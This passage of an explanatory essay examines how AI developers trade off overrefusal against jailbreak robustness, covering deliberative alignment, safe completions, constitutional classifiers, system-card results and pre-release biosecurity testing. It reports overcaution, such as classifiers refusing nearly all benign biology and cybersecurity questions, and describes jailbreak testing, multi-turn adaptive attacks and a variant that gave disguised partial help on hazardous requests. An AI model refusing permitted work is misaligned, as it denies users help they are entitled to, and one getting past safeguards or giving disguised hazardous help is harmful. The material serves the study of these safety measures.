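The experiments on training and editing mostly used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Companies also publish evidence about the models they sell, in research papers and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Since late 2024, they have tried to avoid the trade-off by changing the goal of safety training and by having separate classifiers handle some refusals.

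### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes deliberative alignment as training the model to reason over explicit safety principles before it makes a safety-critical decision. This could reduce both overrefusal and successful jailbreaks. By checking requests against a written policy, a model might correctly determine that killing a Python process breaks no rule and that a fictional setting doesn't make a burglary plan acceptable.

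Based on the FORTRESS results, Knight and colleagues suggest that deliberative alignment made OpenAI's reasoning models more robust, but o3 also refused more benign prompts than GPT-4o did. Some unsafe behaviour also remains after deliberative alignment, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model, the model as it was before safety training.

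In August 2025 OpenAI changed the goal of its safety training again, introducing safe completions in GPT-5. A model trained to either answer fully or refuse has to guess the user's purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives, and neither a full answer nor a refusal is right in all three cases.

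The accompanying paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), describes two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reason over the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's answers, penalizing unsafe content more heavily the more severe it is and rewarding helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safe alternative.

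A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this favours partial answers. If the reward is helpfulness minus severity, a full technical answer might score 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, general guidance 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and a refusal 0. The model therefore scores highest by giving general guidance, whoever is asking. If it could only answer in full or refuse, it would refuse, and the person planning the display would get no help.

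In both controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI found that safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts (those with both innocent and harmful uses), reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the models substantially more helpful. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

A model that handles dual-use questions well may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, though. Safe completions should help against prompts that disguise the user's purpose, because the model's response depends less on that purpose. They should help less against attacks that make the model misjudge how dangerous its own answer is.

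Refusal counts don't measure whether such partial answers are safe. OpenAI's evaluations have used an automatic grader with separate measures for whether an output was unsafe under the company's policies and whether the model complied with a benign request.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard that doesn't require changing the chat model. The developer writes a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden in a dangerous field, and trains classifiers to apply it to both users' messages and the chat model's replies. The developer can cover a new field by writing another constitution, as the team did for dangerous chemistry.

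In automated tests, the classifiers substantially improved robustness to jailbreaks that the team had not used to train them. Some of these jailbreaks used entirely new strategies, and others targeted systems guarded by classifiers. On 5,000 random conversations from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This was the smallest increase of any defence in the comparison, but the classifiers required noticeably more computation.

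*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computational overhead with a two-stage cascade. A lightweight probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more computation. The classifier can be slow because it seldom runs. If it added 50% to the computation for each exchange it checked, it would add only 0.055 × 50%, or 2.75%, on average. The whole system's actual overhead was 3.5%.

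Anthropic ran the new system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The system refused 0.05% of queries. Testers found no universal jailbreak, which the paper defines as a method that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system was also the most robust of those the team compared, and the cheapest to run.

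The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% came without a loss of robustness, which suggests that the classifier got better and not just more lenient. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an increase in the refusal rate per conversation and the second is a refusal rate per query. If each query in a five-query conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, the conversation would have about a 0.25% chance of containing at least one refusal.

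An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of queries concern a guarded subject and all blocked queries are among them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of those queries are blocked. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how uneven the burden can be. When its classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as finding no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

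People who tested Fable 5 on technical subjects got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's system card describes very low overrefusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. This is compatible with the testers' results because the classifiers guard other subjects most heavily.

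### The model's robustness and the system's

Once classifiers surround a model, an attacker has to get past both. Let f be the share of harmless requests that the model refuses and g the share that the classifiers block. If the two err independently, then:

harmless requests refused = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

attacks that succeed = (share the classifiers miss) × (share the model answers)

The next table adds classifiers to the earlier threshold model, in which raising the refusal threshold from 1 to 2 reduces overrefusal. The classifiers are assumed to block 0.05% of harmless requests and miss 5% of attacks. The 5% is invented for illustration.

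| System | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1, no classifiers | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Threshold 2, no classifiers | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Threshold 1, with classifiers | 15.9% | 0.8% |
| Threshold 2, with classifiers | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The higher threshold lowers robustness by 34 percentage points without classifiers, but by less than two with them. A developer with good classifiers could therefore remove most of the model's mistaken refusals and still have a system much harder to jailbreak than the cautious model alone. However, about three times as many attacks succeed at the higher threshold with or without classifiers, a difference that a persistent attacker would notice.

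It is also optimistic to assume that the classifiers and the model fail independently, because a disguise that hides harm from a classifier may hide it from the model too. If the model answered every attack that the classifiers missed, its own refusals would add no protection, and 5% of attacks would succeed at either threshold.

A deployed system can block harmful requests even when its underlying model rarely refuses them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a benchmark of hazardous biology tasks that a model should refuse. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full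 production safeguards, the system blocked 100%. Tests of the finished product alone would not have detected the drop in the model's own refusals.

SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because attackers may bypass classifiers and a company may switch them off for trusted users. Refusals also matter for harms that no classifier covers, and for models with published weights, because whoever runs them can leave the classifiers out.

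The early variant also sometimes gave partial help by replacing the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and assisting with that instead. SecureBio warns that this assistance could still apply to the dangerous material, even if the answer looks safe by itself.

OpenAI also makes the model's refusals more conservative for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. In the threshold model, suppose that these accounts send 1% of harmless requests and 60% of attacks. If the developer keeps the threshold at 1 for them and raises it to 2 for everyone else, the model refuses 2.4% of harmless requests and answers 29.5% of attacks. Raising it to 2 for everyone would change those figures to 2.3% and 50%. The benefit depends on identifying attackers correctly, and almost all of the extra refusals fall on innocent users in the flagged group.

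### Successive models

Among OpenAI's releases, GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) shows the clearest sign of a trade-off. It generally refused fewer requests for mature content than its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. The same system card reports that its score on a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT fell from 0.976 to 0.878. If the score is the share of attacks that produced no unsafe answer, the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 12.2%.

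OpenAI located the regression in the "illicit" category, not in mature content. This is consistent with permissiveness spreading from mature content to illicit requests, but an unrelated change in training could have produced the same figures. Whether to answer requests for mature content is also partly a policy choice, so answering more of them isn't simply correcting mistakes.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on both jailbreak resistance and overrefusal. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer excessive caveats. On OpenAI's plot of safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, the new model does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

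The jailbreak tests in the card were run without the production classifiers, so they measure the model's own robustness. One test uses fixed prompts written by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on these prompts, so the test exaggerates the improvement. Astra was also trained against some of the attackers, although half the prompts came from one that was not used in its training.

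The other test is more informative because it avoids two of the earlier objections to jailbreak tests, that they reuse old prompts and allow only one attempt. Attackers talk with the model and adapt their strategy to its answers, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n conversations. Its success rate at n is therefore 1 − ASR(n), counting each conversation as one attempt. Astra beat earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

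The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the card for the October update that brought them to ChatGPT. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the card, both models withstood multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every limit on the number of attempts. GPT-6 Sol's safety score on severe biological and chemical threats rose from 0.954 to 0.980, and its score on dual-use prompts in that field from 0.945 to 0.971. Neither score measures how many harmless questions the model refuses.

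In the next release, by contrast, jailbreak resistance regressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a statement from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw the regression. Mowshowitz interprets the statement to mean that the adjustment only partly made up for the loss. The statement doesn't show that reducing overrefusal caused the regression, but it suggests that OpenAI treats the refusal boundary as a way to adjust jailbreak resistance, at least for dangerous subjects, as in the threshold model.

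Anthropic's reports on Claude Fable 5.1 cover the whole system, including its classifiers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it than for less capable models because of its hacking ability, and accepts that the classifiers will block some benign work. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though reducing false positives could have weakened robustness in ways too small to produce one.

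Google DeepMind's model cards are harder to use because they give changes from the previous model instead of absolute rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports low unjustified refusals and a rate of text safety violations 1.17 percentage points higher than for Gemini 3.6 Flash. That increase would double the old rate if it was about 1%, but would be minor if it was 20%. The next card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, describes safety as similar again and unjustified refusals as low. Small losses can add up over several releases, even if each is "similar" to the last. For a larger model, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports better overall safety and tone than Gemini 3.0 Pro, with unjustified refusals still low. All three sets of results come from automated tests rather than red teaming, in which people or programs actively try to break the model, so they provide little evidence about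 jailbreaks.

### Why the cards cannot isolate refusal tuning

GPT-6 Astra differed from its predecessor in its pretraining data, the grading used in reinforcement learning and the methods used to train it against jailbreaks. Suppose that the new robustness training alone would have raised its refusal of cyber jailbreaks from 59% to 96%, and that reducing overrefusal then lowered it by 4.5 points. The published figure would still be 91.5%. A large gain from robustness training can therefore hide a loss caused by reducing overrefusal, and the effect of an unrelated fault in training can be mistaken for such a loss.

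The measurements change between releases too. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so scores from different cards generally aren't comparable. Even within one card, the figures for an earlier model may come from a later version than the one first released. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests before evaluating Claude Sonnet 5, which it describes as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall.

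Most of the test prompts are private. This keeps them out of training data, but outsiders can't run the same attacks on another company's model or check whether the "harmless" requests are harmless. Some test sets also favour the newer model. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so a new model might do better on those even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

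The two GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested without classifiers come close to a controlled comparison. They shared a checkpoint, but one refused 2.1% of a set of hazardous requests and the other refused all of them. SecureBio's tests also included BioTIER, which measures both refusal of hazardous biology questions and compliance with benign ones. A developer could make the comparison that system cards lack by running BioTIER on both variants and doing a new jailbreak search against each.
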